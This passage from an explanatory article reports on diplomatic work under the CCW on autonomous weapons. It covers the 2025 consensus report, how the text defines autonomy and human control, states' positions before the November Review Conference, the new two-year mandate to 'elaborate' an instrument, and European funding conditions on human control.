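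Some of the practical detail is missing. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply judgement and control in practice. France listed several subjects the experts still had to work on, including limits on how far a system may change its own mission parameters. The chair's April list had included such a limit, which matters a great deal for any weapon that works out of contact with its operators.

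A few hours before the adoption, Turkey said it understood the references to control as creating no legal standard beyond existing law and not requiring constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. The point about constant control fits Italy's description of the text. The consensus settled little, however, since Turkey sees no new standard in the same elements that Austria regards as the basis for a treaty.

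The text's description of an autonomous weapon is stricter than its wording on control. The chair told members that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, not what its designers intended. A drone like the Altius, which can carry out a whole mission alone, would seem to count even if an operator approves every target. The American directive, by contrast, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if the military intends it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A test of capability makes it harder for an army to avoid the rules by making promises about how it will use a weapon.

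The UN and American definitions nearly agree on groups of targets. The chair explained that people must have identified a "specific group of targets" themselves, and that naming a class of object isn't enough.

### Two more years, and who wanted what

The consensus report left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference in November. These were the positions of some of the main participants in the weeks beforehand:

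| State or organisation | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, South Africa | A mandate to negotiate |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, perhaps with some non-binding parts |
| France | Preferably negotiations, but willing to accept another mandate |
| United Kingdom | A mandate with broad support that built on the report |
| United States | Several years of detailed work, with more meetings each year |
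| Russia | More discussion and no new restrictions |
| China | A mandate that everyone could accept |
| India | Time to deliberate, and no obstacles to research |
| Turkey | Nothing that would lead to a binding treaty |
| Red Cross | A binding treaty with specific bans and limits |

Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025 a group of 42 states had declared that it was ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that wants a treaty, was more impatient and argued that one year would be enough.

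In November the members gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. This goes further than the previous mandate, under which the group only had to formulate elements of an instrument. In UN practice, "elaborate" can include writing a treaty, as it did for the committee that wrote the 2024 convention on cybercrime, although that committee's mandate, unlike this one, named a convention as the goal.

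Each side got part of what it wanted. Austria and its allies got work on an actual text, the United States got a mandate of more than one year, and Russia and Turkey avoided any commitment to a treaty. A binding protocol would create duties for the states that joined it, rather than only the expectations that a political declaration would create. Because the CCW works by consensus, any member can still block the result in 2028.

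Willing states could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. They could ask for much stricter control because no opponent could veto the text. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and since 2025 five of Russia's European neighbours have decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. South Africa, Russia and India oppose moving to another forum, though South Africa wants a negotiating mandate. A strict treaty without the main military powers might mostly bind the countries least likely to build these weapons.

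### European limits without a treaty

European governments agree on the principle of human control but set different limits. Germany treats meaningful human control as a legal requirement, and its armed forces' guidelines reject lethal systems that operate without it. France would ban weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate "partially autonomous" ones. Almost any weapon that a commander launches on purpose could count as partially autonomous, so the ban is narrower than it sounds. Britain has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any, but it defines these as weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves it much of the flexibility that the United States wants.

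Funding conditions may enforce the principle sooner than a treaty would. The European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for military research, requires meaningful human control over lethal decisions as a condition of funding, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026). A company that ignores the condition can lose its grant, and the EU doesn't need Russia's consent to withhold it. However, the condition applies only to companies that seek this funding, and European programmes still depend heavily on American cloud services, software and computing parts. A European army could demand strict human control and still have trouble checking how an American supplier's software generates its proposed targets.
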